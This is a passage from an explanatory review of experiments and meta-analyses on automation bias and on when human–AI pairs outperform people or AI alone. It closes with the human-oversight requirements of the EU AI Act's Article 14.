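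The 53% figure is also strangely low. A recruiter who was right 72% of the time and ignored the weaker AI would still agree with it on about 61% of applications, if the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Either recruiters tended to go against this AI, or their errors and the AI's had an unusual pattern, or the measure counts something narrower than agreement.

The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to how reliable they think an AI is, but weak evidence that employers should choose a worse one. We can also learn little from it about easy pictures, because recruiters were wrong on more than a quarter of applications without help and had much more to gain from good advice.

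### Results from hundreds of other experiments

The tissue-sample results can look like an exception compared with the wider literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

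People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), and better than both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). Vicente and Matute's participants were more accurate on their own than the AI was, so on that pattern they should have gained from its help, but they did worse with it.

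One reason is that people classifying the tissue samples had almost no room to improve with the AI's help. They misclassified only 1.3% of the samples, and most of their errors were on samples that the AI always got wrong. In an experiment on classifying birds that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone were right 81% of the time, and the AI could help with many of the 19% they misclassified. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

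Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. That may be true for classifying birds, but higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out more formally when combining the two helps, by sorting cases by whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. The combination beats the AI alone only if people correct more of the AI's errors than they add, and it beats people alone only if the AI prevents more human errors than it causes.

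Experiment 2 meets the first condition, since checking would correct 650 of the machine's 1,000 errors in 6,000 images. It fails the second by 20 to 290. Campagner and colleagues also show that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone, despite automation bias, if they tend to make different mistakes. In seven clinical case studies, they found that people corrected the AI less when it had a strong advantage, which they call a "dominance trap". This resembles Dell'Acqua's argument, though the case studies didn't randomly vary the AI's quality as his experiment did.

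Later syntheses give much the same picture, with some qualifications. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that, in studies from 2022–23, the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss compared with the better of human and AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

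AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for the new analysis, with only small human checks on their work. The analysis also excluded studies of simple classifiers and simulated aids, such as Vicente and Matute's, so it is better evidence about working with chatbots than about checking image labels.

A lack of feedback may explain some of the disappointing averages. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in those conditions (a difference of 0.34, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). The advantage was larger when the AI also explained its answers.

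None of the papers randomly varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Feedback is also hard to provide in real labelling work, where nobody knows the right answers in advance. A project could give feedback on a small set of images that experts have already labelled, much as Dell'Acqua did with his first 12 applications.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

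The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Providers must enable those people to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the article calls "automation bias", and to disregard or override that output.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. A tool that suggests labels for ordinary photographs would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

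Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law puts too much responsibility on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The labelling experiments give some support to the first concern. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, a warning reduced how often people followed wrong labels by about 9 percentage points. If it did the same in the 2023 task, the error rate after human checking would fall from 5.8% to about 4.3%, still three times the rate for people working alone.

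Article 14 sets a stricter rule for certain biometric systems. In the wording reproduced by DATUREX GmbH, a data-protection firm, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

Requiring both people to agree is stricter than taking a majority vote of three. If each would accept a wrong identification 35% of the time, both would accept it about 12% of the time. If each erred only 6% of the time, as people did on the 40/60 samples without labels, both would err 0.4% of the time. Working separately stops the two from influencing each other, but seeing the system's answer before they compare the faces can still mislead them both.
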